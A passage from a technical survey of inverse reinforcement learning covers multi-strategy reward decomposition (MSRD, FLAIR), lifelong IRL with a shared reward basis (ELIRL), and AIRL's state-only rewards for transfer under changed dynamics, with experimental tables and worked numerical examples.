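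FLAIR then updates the rewards with MSRD's objective and a *between-class discrimination* objective, which uses the mixture weights to keep the strategy rewards distinct. If a demonstration is 30% topspin, the topspin reward should make it 0.3 times as probable as the pure topspin demonstration. Under the maximum-entropy model, its total topspin reward should therefore be lower by log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Treating a mixture weight as a ratio of probabilities is a modelling choice, because the weight is used to average actions and the demonstrations don't require the two to be equal.

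The main experiment used ten demonstrations each for the pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. FLAIR stored an average of 6.3, 5.3 and 3.3 strategies respectively. The average returns, measured by the true task reward, were:

| Task | Adversarial IRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | −172.7 | −166.4 | −38.5 |
| Lunar lander | −7,418 | −9,895 | −6,347 |
| Bipedal walker | −30,637 | −74,166 | −7,064 |

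The improvement over the better baseline in each task averaged 57%. It was smallest for the lander, where the difference from adversarial IRL was not statistically significant. The returns are so negative partly because Chen and colleagues ran every episode to a fixed length, even after a failure.

The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.953 with the true one for the pendulum, but only 0.614 for the lander and 0.582 for the walker. For the lander and walker, the correlations were 0.586 and 0.401 with MSRD, and 0.502 and 0.281 with adversarial IRL trained on all the demonstrations together. Yet MSRD's policies received less reward on both tasks than those from adversarial IRL trained on each demonstration separately, so a better correlation evidently does not guarantee a better policy.

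Results without between-class discrimination support the same conclusion. In the pendulum, removing it lowered the average return from −38.5 to −129.6 but left the task-reward correlation almost unchanged at 0.954. Between-class discrimination therefore improved the strategies and policies but not the part of the reward that the demonstrators share.

Finding a mixture took 77% fewer episodes than adversarial IRL needed to match the demonstration equally well, and 79% fewer than MSRD needed. These figures exclude the baseline policies that did not match it as well within 10,000 episodes, which were three of ten for adversarial IRL and four of ten for MSRD. They also exclude the earlier training of the policies in the mixture.

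Chen and colleagues then gave FLAIR a sequence of 100 demonstrations. It stored 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for the lander and 6 for the walker, and task performance held up throughout. But 95 of the demonstrations were mixtures of five base policies, so five strategies could in principle have been enough, and few later demonstrators did anything truly new. The task-reward correlation also declined slightly as demonstrations accumulated. Chen and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which keeps changing the reward and can overwrite what was learned earlier.

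A second table-tennis study tested the mixtures with 28 participants, who demonstrated their preferred stroke and later rated the robot's attempts at it. FLAIR's best mixture scored 66.9 out of 80 for accomplishing the task and 96.6 out of 120 for matching the participant's style. A policy trained from scratch on the participant's demonstrations scored 56.6 and 90.0. Chen and colleagues trained both that policy and the four policies in the mixtures by copying demonstrated movements, because adversarial IRL produced nothing usable in the 20 episodes available. The study is good evidence for mixing policies, but it did not test the split between task and strategy rewards.

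### What the demonstrations leave open

The split between task reward and strategy reward is never unique if both are unknown. Adding any function of state and action to the task reward and subtracting it from every demonstrator's strategy reward leaves each demonstrator's total reward unchanged, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two splits.

For the same reason, demonstrations cannot refute the assumption that each demonstrator's reward is the sum of a shared task reward and a strategy reward. The strategy networks can represent almost any function, so any collection of rewards can be split this way. The substantive assumption, which the penalty imposes, is that the strategy rewards are small.

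The estimated task reward can include a style that most demonstrators share. Suppose three people are balancing a pole, and the true task reward is 0 when it is upright and −2 when it leans either way. Two of them prefer a left lean, which adds 1 to their reward for a left lean and subtracts 1 for a right lean. The third prefers a right lean by the same amount. Their total rewards are −1, −1 and −3 for a left lean, and −3, −3 and −1 for a right lean.

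If all three visit these states equally often, the true split gives a penalty of 3 in each leaning state, while a task reward of −1 for a left lean and −3 for a right lean gives a penalty of 2. MSRD's objective therefore scores a task reward that favours the left better than the true one, only because most of the demonstrators favoured the left. With a squared penalty like Gleave and Habryka's, the task reward would be the average of the demonstrators' rewards, about −1.67 for a left lean and −2.33 for a right lean, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The error is harmless while the pole can stand upright, but if the dynamics changed so that it had to lean, a robot trained on this reward would lean left for no reason connected with the task.

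States that only one strategy visits cause a related problem, because the shared network can represent the whole reward there without penalty. Other policies may then move towards those states, and their discriminators will lower the reward again, but this may not fully correct the error.

Differences in consistency can also look like differences in strategy. The maximum-entropy model treats randomness as weak preference, so it could infer rewards R and 2R for two people who have the same preferences but differ in consistency. The method would then have to attribute some of the difference to strategy.

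The penalty is thus a prior belief about how demonstrators are related. Gleave and Habryka state that theirs corresponds to assuming that each person's weights come from a Gaussian distribution around a common mean. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf likewise describe their priors as capturing "our biases" about how tasks or experts are related. In Gleave and Habryka's grid, an intermediate penalty worked best. The strongest one gave erratic results, perhaps because it made the learner too dependent on demonstrations of the other rewards. FLAIR's settings included a penalty weight of 0.01 for strategy rewards and 0.0001 for the task reward, so treating a preference as part of the task is penalized much less than treating it as part of a strategy.

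The FLAIR paper acknowledges that an unrepresentative set of early demonstrations can bias the task reward. It suggests pre-training on a more diverse set, which would help, although someone would still have to decide what counts as diverse.

### Fixing one part to identify the other

The ambiguity largely disappears if one part of the reward is known. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person's reward in each task is the sum of a task reward R, which the learner knows, and a private reward θ, such as a concern for safety, which is the same in every task. One task is not enough to identify θ, but a learner that can choose the tasks can find it to any desired accuracy, up to a constant that does not affect behaviour.

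In their proof, the person in each state can either stay or move permanently to a reference state worth zero, and she stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive. Suppose θ(s) is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With R(s) set to 0 she stays, so θ(s) is at least 0. With R(s) set to −0.5 she leaves, so θ(s) is at most 0.5. Each demonstration halves the remaining range in all states at once, so ten demonstrations narrow it to about 0.002.

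Chen and colleagues (2020) object that assuming every task's reward is known is unrealistic in most applications. The objection is fair, but without that assumption, MSRD has to rely on the penalty to determine the split between the shared task reward and each demonstrator's strategy reward.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, kept the assumption and tested the learned part of the reward by retraining with it, which the MSRD and FLAIR experiments did not do. In their simulated robot arm experiments, the reward for each task, such as closing a drawer, was known, and the reward for moving at a particular speed had to be learned.

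When the speed reward was learned from a single task, the policy trained alongside it moved at the right speed, but a new policy trained on the finished reward did not, even on the same task. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward was only 0.18. A reward learned from demonstrations with several targets in one task worked for new targets, where new policies reached 82% to 93% of the intended speed. In other tasks, new policies reached only 20% to 50% of the intended speed.

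Learning from six tasks with five targets each finally produced a reward that transferred. On an unseen task, a new policy averaged a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a policy trained on the true speed reward and 0.32 for one trained on the task reward alone. The correlation rose to 0.88. Glazer and colleagues kept the manner the same across different tasks, whereas MSRD learns from demonstrators who do the same task in different styles. By analogy, a diverse set of styles should help MSRD find a reusable task reward, but imitating those styles successfully would not prove that it had found one.

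*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers a set of forbidden states shared by all demonstrators, rather than a shared reward, along with separate preferences for each group. This suits rules that no personal preference should outweigh. In a 6 by 6 grid, the method inferred from 20 unlabelled trajectories that water was forbidden both to demonstrators who preferred grass and to those who preferred rock. But it also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because no demonstrator had happened to visit them. Glazer and colleagues argue that hard constraints also cannot express mild preferences, such as saving energy when it is convenient.

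The requirement that every demonstrator be nearly optimal at the task can also be dropped. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does so by working with a set of feasible rewards inferred from several imperfect demonstrators.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* places the common structure in the policies, assuming that the logarithm of each task's policy is a combination of the same few basis functions. The learner can then solve one inverse problem per basis function instead of one per task, and still recover a distinct reward for each task. With 128 tasks, this was up to 13 times as fast as solving them separately.

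## Lifelong inverse reinforcement learning: a shared basis for successive tasks

The method in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits its basis functions to demonstrations of all the tasks together. A household robot would rarely have all these demonstrations in advance. Its owner might teach it to load the dishwasher one month and to set the table the next, and would not want to demonstrate either task dozens of times. *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) uses a similar example to introduce *lifelong IRL*, in which tasks arrive one after another and the learner keeps building on what it already knows.

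Each task consists of several demonstrations and an MDP without its reward. The learner knows when one task ends and the next begins, but not how many tasks there will be, what they will be like or in what order they will come. Its owner may ask it at any time to perform any task it has met so far, so transfer has to work in both directions. The dishwasher lessons should make table-setting easier to learn, since both involve handling crockery, and the table-setting lessons should improve the learned reward for the dishwasher without new dishwasher demonstrations. In *ELLA*, Ruvolo and Eaton (2013) call this improvement of earlier tasks *reverse transfer*.

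Tanwani and Billard's mini-golf system also learned from experts one at a time, but it did not later improve its imitation of earlier ones. Amin and colleagues also studied a sequence of tasks, but with only one unknown reward, whereas each task in lifelong IRL has its own unknown reward.

### Building rewards from shared parts

Mendez and colleagues call their algorithm Efficient Lifelong IRL (ELIRL). It assumes that each task's reward is linear in d known features, with weights

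w_t = B c_t

The *basis* B is a matrix with d rows and k columns, shared by all tasks. Each column is a list of feature weights, so it defines a simple reward function, such as a penalty for breaking things. The k coefficients in c_t set how much each column contributes to the reward for task t, and most of them should be zero.

For a single task with n_t demonstrations, the maximum-entropy loss is

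ℓ_t(w) = −(1/n_t) Σ_j log P(ζ_j | w) = log Z_t(w) − w · f̄_t

where f̄_t is the average discounted feature total in the demonstrations, and the last expression leaves out terms that don't depend on w. Over N tasks, the learner would ideally choose B to minimise

(1/N) Σ_t min over c_t of [ ℓ_t(B c_t) + κ‖c_t‖₁ ] + λ‖B‖²

Here ‖c_t‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and penalizing it drives many of them to exactly zero. The penalty on the squared entries of B prevents the learner from reducing the first penalty just by making the basis huge and the coefficients tiny.

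Minimising this directly would be far too slow, because every time B changed, the learner would have to revisit every old task's demonstrations and solve its decision problem again. ELIRL avoids this with two approximations that Ruvolo and Eaton devised for supervised learning.

One of them replaces each task's loss with a quadratic. Let ŵ_t be the weights that minimise ℓ_t for that task alone. The slope of the loss is zero there, so its second-order expansion is

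ℓ_t(w) ≈ ℓ_t(ŵ_t) + ½ (w − ŵ_t)ᵀ H_t (w − ŵ_t)

The matrix of second derivatives, H_t, is the covariance of the feature totals over the trajectories that the model predicts under ŵ_t. If the number of broken plates varies widely across those trajectories, a small error in the plate weight changes the predicted behaviour considerably, and the loss rises steeply. If a feature never varies, its weight can take any value without affecting the loss. The other approximation is to fix a task's coefficients once the learner has moved on to the next task.

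A new task then takes four steps:

1. Run ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on its demonstrations to find ŵ_t.
2. Solve the task for the reward ŵ_t, simulate some trajectories and use their covariance as H_t.
3. Keep B fixed, and choose c_t to minimise (ŵ_t − B c_t)ᵀ H_t (ŵ_t − B c_t) + κ‖c_t‖₁. This is *sparse coding*, and standard software for the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty, can do it quickly.
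4. Keep all the coefficients fixed, and solve for the new basis:

λB + (1/N) Σ_t H_t B c_t c_tᵀ = (1/N) Σ_t H_t ŵ_t c_tᵀ

(The missing factor of ½ only rescales κ and λ.) The equation is linear in B, and the learner can keep both sums as running totals, so it can discard old demonstrations. Sparse coding and the basis update take time of order k²d³, and estimating H_t from M trajectories adds a term of order Md², neither of which grows with the number of tasks.

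### Two basis vectors and three tasks

Suppose the household robot has three features: glasses broken, plates broken and spills. The owner gives a broken glass and a broken plate a weight of −5 each, but the robot has few demonstrations, so its estimates are noisy. It infers (−6, −3, 0) for loading the dishwasher and (0, 0, −4) for watering the plants. With k = 2, it can use these two estimates as its first basis vectors, which is how Mendez and colleagues initialise B. For the third task, setting the table, it infers (−4, −7, −0.1).

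To keep the arithmetic simple, let every H_t be the identity matrix, κ be 1 and λ be negligible. The best coefficient for the table on the dishwasher vector, before the small effect of the penalty, is

(4 × 6 + 7 × 3) / (6² + 3²) = 45/45 = 1

A coefficient of 0.025 on the plant vector would account for the −0.1. But it would reduce the squared error by only 0.01 while adding 0.025 to the penalty, so the coefficient stays at zero. The basis update then moves the dishwasher vector to roughly the average of the two estimates that use it.

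| Task | Weights learned alone | Coefficients (rounded) | Weights after the basis update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the dishwasher | (−6, −3, 0) | (1, 0) | (−5, −5, −0.05) |
| Water the plants | (0, 0, −4) | (0, 1) | (0, 0, −4) |
| Set the table | (−4, −7, −0.1) | (1, 0) | (−5, −5, −0.05) |

The reward for the table is now better than one the robot could have learned from that task alone. The reward for the dishwasher has also improved, without any new demonstrations of that task.

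The arithmetic would have been the same if the owner did care less about the plates that go in the dishwasher, and averaging would then have erased a real difference. A third basis vector could represent that difference, but it could also fit noise. Mendez and colleagues chose k, the number of basis vectors, from their knowledge of the test domains, and a reviewer of *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asked how to choose it in other domains.

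### Revising old coefficients and changing the features

The learner fits a task's coefficients to the basis it has when it first meets the task. If the basis later changes a lot, the product B c_t may drift away from the right reward, which is a form of *negative transfer*. Mendez and colleagues therefore offer a variant, ELIRLre, that repeats the sparse coding step with the current basis whenever the learner returns to an old task. This needs no new demonstrations or further IRL, because the target is still ŵ_t. ELIRLre must store ŵ_t and H_t for every task, so its memory use grows with the number of tasks, but its time per task does not.

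Because the basis consists of feature weights, tasks can have different states, actions and dynamics as long as they share features. When the features differ as well, Mendez and colleagues sort the tasks into groups with a common feature space and write

w_t = Ψ_g B c_t

where Ψ_g is a matrix, learned for group g, that converts the shared vectors into weights on that group's features. They tested this on 40 kinds of grid world, with sides of 5 to 24 cells and objects in three or five colours, using ten tasks of each kind and 16 demonstrations per task. Sharing across groups gave more accurate rewards than sharing only within them. Re-optimising the old coefficients helped here too, since a task from an unfamiliar group can change the basis considerably. The actions were the same throughout, as another reviewer of *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* noticed, so transfer between different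 sets of actions is possible on paper but remained untested.

The first step can also use a different IRL method. For continuous states and actions, Mendez and colleagues used one that assumes deterministic dynamics and only locally optimal demonstrations. Across 50 navigation tasks on a plane, ELIRL did better than this method alone once it had seen enough tasks.

### Objectworld and Highway

The main experiments used two simulators with 100 tasks each. Objectworld is a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, each of which gives a constant reward or penalty throughout the 5 by 5 square around it. Each task assigns random values between −10 and 5 to two, three or four of the five outer colours. The objects also have inner colours, which don't affect the reward. The 217 features record the distance to the nearest object of each colour. In Highway, each task is a driver on a three-lane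 road who prefers the left or the right lane and one of two speeds, with random strengths. It has 71 features, 64 of which describe the distances to other cars and don't matter to any driver.

The demonstrations came from programs that had solved each task optimally, with 32 per task in Objectworld and 256 in Highway, each 16 steps long. Mendez and colleagues standardised the learned and true rewards and took the distance between them as the *reward difference*. The *value difference* is how far a policy retrained on the learned reward falls short of optimal. They measured it in a new random instance of each task, with the objects in different places but the same rules.

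They trained the basis on between 10 and 100 tasks and evaluated it on all 100 each time, averaging over 20 random orders. The baselines learned every task separately. One was plain maximum-entropy IRL, which ELIRL uses in its first step, and the other was GPIRL, a stronger method that fits non-linear rewards with Gaussian processes. After enough tasks, ELIRL had lower reward and value differences than maximum-entropy IRL. ELIRLre also beat GPIRL. The extra computation was slight:

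| Method | Objectworld, seconds per task | Highway, seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 16.6 | 18.3 |
| ELIRL | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| ELIRLre | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| GPIRL | 1,008.2 | 392.1 |

Transfer to earlier tasks was mostly positive. Mendez and colleagues compared the error in each reward when the learner first met the task with the error after all 100 tasks, and found that errors generally fell. With the original coefficients, errors rose for some of the earliest tasks, but re-optimising the coefficients reduced this negative transfer and made the gains larger. It makes sense that the earliest tasks were the most exposed, because their coefficients were fitted before the largest changes to the basis. Ruvolo and Eaton proved that the change in the basis from one task to the next shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

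Ideally, each column of the learned basis in Objectworld would have represented one colour, but the basis only partly separated the colours. One column responded to orange alone, another combined green with yellow, and a third combined green, blue and yellow. This mixing does not harm reuse, because the basis affects a policy only through the product B c_t, and many different bases can give the same products.

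Mendez and colleagues also compared ELIRL with Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' clustering method, which was too slow for the full Objectworld. On 30 smaller tasks with five demonstrations each, ELIRL was more accurate and took 1.1 seconds per task, while clustering took 1,239 seconds. The accuracy result is less impressive than the speed because clustering assumes that many tasks have the same reward, so it is at a disadvantage if nearly every task has different random values.

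These results support the claim that related tasks can improve one another's rewards. They are weaker evidence that lifelong learning reduces the number of demonstrations needed, which was the original motivation, because the main experiments kept that number fixed. A reviewer of *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doubted that ordinary users would supply 32 or 256 trajectories for each of dozens of tasks. A comparison of ELIRL's error with, say, eight demonstrations and the baseline's error with 32 would have been useful.

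The tasks also suit the method well, because Mendez and colleagues built every reward from a few reusable parts (colours in one simulator, lanes and speeds in the other). Part of the gain probably came from learning which features never matter. That benefit is real, but household tasks may not divide so cleanly.

### Where a shared basis breaks down

Suppose the robot's fourth task is a party where the guests smash plates for fun but want their glasses intact, with weights (−5, 5, 0). These weights are almost exactly at right angles to the crockery vector (−5, −5, −0.05), and the plant vector doesn't help represent them either, so sparse coding sets both coefficients to zero. The robot's reward is then zero everywhere, which is much worse than the reward it had learned from the party alone.

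The basis update does not fix this. Each task enters the equation for B only through terms multiplied by its coefficients, so a task whose coefficients are all zero affects the basis only by increasing N. This may be rare when B has more columns, but in general, the less a new task resembles the old ones, the less it influences the basis. Using ŵ_t when B c_t fits badly would be a sensible precaution. FLAIR, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead adds a strategy when no mixture of its existing ones works.

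One basis vector can serve two tasks with opposite preferences, because its coefficient can change sign between them. A reviewer asked about such a case, in which dropping an object is bad in one task and good in another, as when a robot carries a tray and later clears up rubbish. But if dropping things is good over the bin and bad everywhere else in the same task, someone has to supply a feature for "dropped over the bin" before a linear reward can represent the preference.

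The quadratic approximation is least reliable when demonstrations are scarce, which is when transfer would be most useful. A task affects the basis only through ŵ_t and H_t, and the approximation is expanded around ŵ_t even when that estimate is poor. H_t does not correct for this, because it measures how much predicted trajectories vary, not the number of demonstrations. A task with two demonstrations therefore gets as much weight in the objective as one with 200. Mendez and colleagues chose equal weights to give every task the same importance, but weights that reflected the amount of evidence might work better.

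ELIRL also requires the dynamics of every task, both to run maximum-entropy IRL and to estimate H_t. Its version of maximum-entropy IRL assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour, although 30% of actions in both simulators had a random outcome. Its convergence proof, taken from ELLA, assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution. The experiments met that condition by shuffling the tasks, but it would not hold if an owner taught kitchen chores for a year and then moved on to the garden.

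The basis can also be learned without demonstrations. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) builds one in advance by ordinary reinforcement learning on many tasks, then infers a new reward from fewer than 100 trajectories. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning likewise learns a prior over tasks beforehand. Both approaches depend on the early tasks being representative. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points to the same assumption in work on successor features, which are feature expectations computed from each state and action. The transfer guarantees in that work require future rewards to fit the shared features.

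### What work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes

Several newer methods do not require the times of task changes as input. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider one demonstrator whose reward changes at unknown times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. They also look for a small set of unknown features whose combinations give the reward at every time step, which is ELIRL's factorisation with time steps in place of tasks. Their approach requires the dynamics and a good estimate of the demonstrator's policy at each step.

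The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* uses a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier in the trajectory, to estimate which of K rewards is active at each step. It inferred separate rewards for seeking water, returning home and exploring, using the movements of ten thirsty mice in a 127-location maze. It predicted unseen movements better than an earlier switching model, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. It is not a lifelong learner, because it needs a model of the dynamics, a value for K and all the trajectories before it starts.

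Other methods update a reward while demonstrations are still arriving. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) revises it after every step of an unfinished trajectory, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so for neural-network rewards without storing past trajectories. The algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) can follow a reward that jumps without warning, because it never reduces the size of its updates. This helps it track the current reward, but a lifelong learner also has to keep the old ones.

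ELIRL's dependence on hand-made features is easier to remove. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns its basis functions from behaviour and needs only the recorded transitions, not the source dynamics in advance. However, it does not learn the tasks in sequence, and it assumes that they all share one environment. It does explain clearly when sharing can replace missing data. The data for one task need not include every state, but the tasks whose data include a given state must together cover all the directions in the basis.

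The transfer experiment used a simulated recommender system whose users tire of topics. Removing recommendations from each user's favourite genre pushed users into states missing from their own demonstrations. For each additional 10% of time spent in such states, the return of policies from two rival methods fell by about 17 percentage points, while the return with shared basis functions did not change measurably. Planning for the changed system still required knowing its dynamics.

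A new task can also require fewer demonstrations, at least when there is plenty of data on related tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, combine a few demonstrations of a new task with many of related ones and let the learner practise. In navigation and manipulation tasks with varying objects and layouts, their method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best baseline for each task. The method requires the related demonstrations from the start and does not go back to improve performance on those tasks.

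Training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, a problem that ELIRL's running totals largely avoid. In *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026), a robot learned three simulated tasks in sequence, using a reward derived from expert videos. Without replaying old experience or protecting important network parameters, it could still learn the last task reasonably well, but its average success across the tasks fell sharply. Both safeguards act on the policy, so the experiment is more about retaining skills than accumulating rewards.

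The reward is even less explicit in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which trains a language model to respond without a demonstration as it would with one. This is mathematically equivalent to maximising an implicit reward. One model trained this way learned three tasks in succession while keeping its performance on the earlier ones. But the implicit reward depends on the model's own probabilities, and the method does not produce a separate reward function that another learner could reuse.

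## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: a reward meant to survive changed dynamics

Even a learner that produces a separate reward function may learn one that works only under the source environment's dynamics, as a three-state example shows. An agent starts in state s₀, where action L leads to s₁ and action R leads to s₂, and then stays forever in the state it reaches. Each step in s₁ gives a reward of 1, and the other two states give 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, s₁ has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so L has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and R has a value of 0.

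Potential shaping, with a potential of 10 at s₁ and 0 elsewhere, adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for the step from s₀ to s₁. Each later step in s₁ then earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Because L always leads to s₁, a learner can write the shaped reward as a function of state and action alone, with 9 for taking L in s₀ and 0 for everything else. L is still worth 9 and R is still worth 0, so no demonstration in this world can distinguish the new reward from the true one.

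Then someone swaps the exits, so that L leads to s₂ and R leads to s₁. The right choice is now R, but the learned reward is still 9 for L because it includes the old dynamics. A policy retrained on this reward goes to s₂ and never receives any true reward.

This happened because the learner assigned the reward to the action instead of its result. If it had recorded 9 for moving from s₀ to s₁, whatever the action, retraining would have led to R, so shaping alone was not the cause.

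### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn rewards that survive such changes. Their method, AIRL, is the form of adversarial IRL on which MSRD and FLAIR build. Its discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) )

D is the estimated probability that a step came from a demonstration. The learner knows π, its own current policy, so it only has to fit f. Training alternates, as in MSRD, between adjusting f and improving the policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s). The second term is, on average, the usual bonus for randomness, so the policy is solving an entropy-regularised problem with f as the reward. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches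 the demonstrator's and D is ½ everywhere. In that case exp f equals the demonstrator's probability of taking the action, and the formula for an entropy-regularised policy gives

f = log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This difference is the *advantage* of the action. It works as a reward in the source environment, but it already includes everything the action leads to there. In the three-state world, it is about 0 for L and −9 for R, which is the faulty reward with 9 subtracted from both actions. A learner that let f be any function of state and action would therefore fail when the exits were swapped.

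Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h is a potential that can absorb the shaping. After training, the learner discards h and retrains on g. In the three-state world, g can be 1 in s₁ and 0 elsewhere, and h can equal the state values of 9, 10 and 0. This g is the true reward, and it leads to R after the swap. PEMIRL, which infers a new task's reward from one demonstration, later built on the same kind of discriminator.

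### When the split recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward r plus a constant under certain conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and f must have reached the advantage. With deterministic dynamics, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to AIRL's f and rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ( V(s′) − h(s′) )

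The left-hand side does not depend on the next state, so V − h must be the same for every state that the agent can reach in one step from s. Fu and colleagues call any two such states *linked*, along with any two states joined by a chain of these links. The last condition, *decomposability*, is that all states are linked. V − h is then the same everywhere, so g can differ from r only by a constant. The constant is harmless if the process never ends, but if episodes can end early, a negative constant may make the agent try to end them sooner.

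The three-state world does not satisfy decomposability, because no action leads to s₀. The learner could set g(s₀) to 5 and raise h(s₀) from 9 to 14 without changing f. This error does no harm when the exits are swapped, since the agent still leaves s₀ at once. But in a new environment where the agent could wait in s₀, it would stay there for a learned reward of 5 per step instead of collecting 1 per step in s₁, and would earn no true reward. If the demonstrator had also been able to wait in s₀, all three states would have been linked, and AIRL could have ruled this error out.

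The argument is weaker when the dynamics are random. Fu and colleagues state a related theorem without assuming determinism, but with random outcomes, only the average of V − h over the possible next states has to be the same for each action. Links between states are then not enough. For example, if every action leads to the same random draw from all the states, every state is linked to every other, but the demonstrator's choices have no consequences and reveal nothing about which states she likes.

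Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give more general conditions for recovering a reward that does not depend on the action. Their count of the unknowns helps to explain why this restriction is so powerful. With n states and k actions, a reward on states and actions has nk unknown values. An entropy-regularised demonstrator's policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n values free, one for each state, however much data the learner has. A reward on states alone has only n unknowns, so a single demonstrator's policy can be enough to recover it if the actions lead to sufficiently different places.

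Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that any reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because a shaped reward that depends on the next state, such as 9 for moving from s₀ to s₁, also gives the right policy under all dynamics. Their proof uses a three-state example much like the one above and shows only that a reward can fail if it depends on the action.

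Restricting the reward to states is a drawback when the demonstrator's own reward depends on actions, commonly through a penalty for effort. Fu and colleagues tested imitation in an unchanged environment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose reward includes a penalty for large actions. AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions but only 891.9 with a reward on states, compared with 1,811.2 for the demonstrator. The drop was much smaller for a simulated four-legged "ant", from 1,238.6 with a reward on states and actions to 1,089.3 with a reward on states.

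### The shifted maze and the disabled ant

Two tests measured transfer to new dynamics. In the first, a point had to go around a wall to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around was on the left during training and on the right in the test, so repeating the demonstrated path would lead into the wall. In the second, the ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs.

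Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. They retrained policies on the rewards from both methods. They also tried GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that does not aim to recover a reward, by putting its trained policy directly into the new environment. For a ceiling, they trained a policy on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

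| Method | Reward depends on | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy reused | No reward transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | Known reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL with a reward on states and actions did slightly worse than reusing GAIL's policy, while AIRL with a reward on states alone came close to the ceiling. But restricting the reward to states does not help a method that has failed to learn the original task, as GAN-GCL's scores show.

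AIRL partly succeeded on the ant. Its state-only reward produced a new gait, in which the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while the other transfer methods did not move the ant forwards at all. But the ant trained on AIRL's reward earned well under half as much as the ant trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe performance in their transfer tests as optimal or near-optimal, which is more accurate for the maze than for the ant.

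A smaller test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the other version recovered a shaped reward.

### A rank condition and random matrices

Later researchers often had trouble getting AIRL's rewards to transfer, and some blamed the decomposability condition. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it too restrictive and hard to verify. They replace it with a condition on a matrix P, which contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows the demonstrator's policy. For γ close to 1, they claim that a state-only reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if

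rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states and I is the identity matrix. Each row of P adds up to 1, so P − I turns any list of equal numbers into zeros, and its rank cannot be higher than |S| − 1. The condition says that it does this to no other kind of list. In terms of movement, the world must not contain two separate regions that the demonstrator can enter but never leave.

Since P is usually unknown, Zhang and colleagues ask how likely the condition is to hold for a random P. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely. They then use random matrix theory to describe the singular values of P − I, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks different directions. One singular value is always 0. With high probability, all the others differ from 1 by at most an amount of order |S|^(−1/4),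 so the condition holds by a wide margin when there are many states.

This happens because when a state can lead to thousands of others, each probability is tiny, so P − I behaves almost like −I except on lists of equal numbers. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states showed the same pattern. It also held when Zhang and colleagues added barriers to the model by setting some probabilities to zero, although the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers became wider.

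But under a flat Dirichlet distribution, the agent can jump from any state to any other, which a robot or an agent in a maze can't do. For an agent that moves left or right at random along a row of 100 cells, and stays put when it hits an end wall, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is about 0.0005, so the rank condition still holds but with almost no margin.

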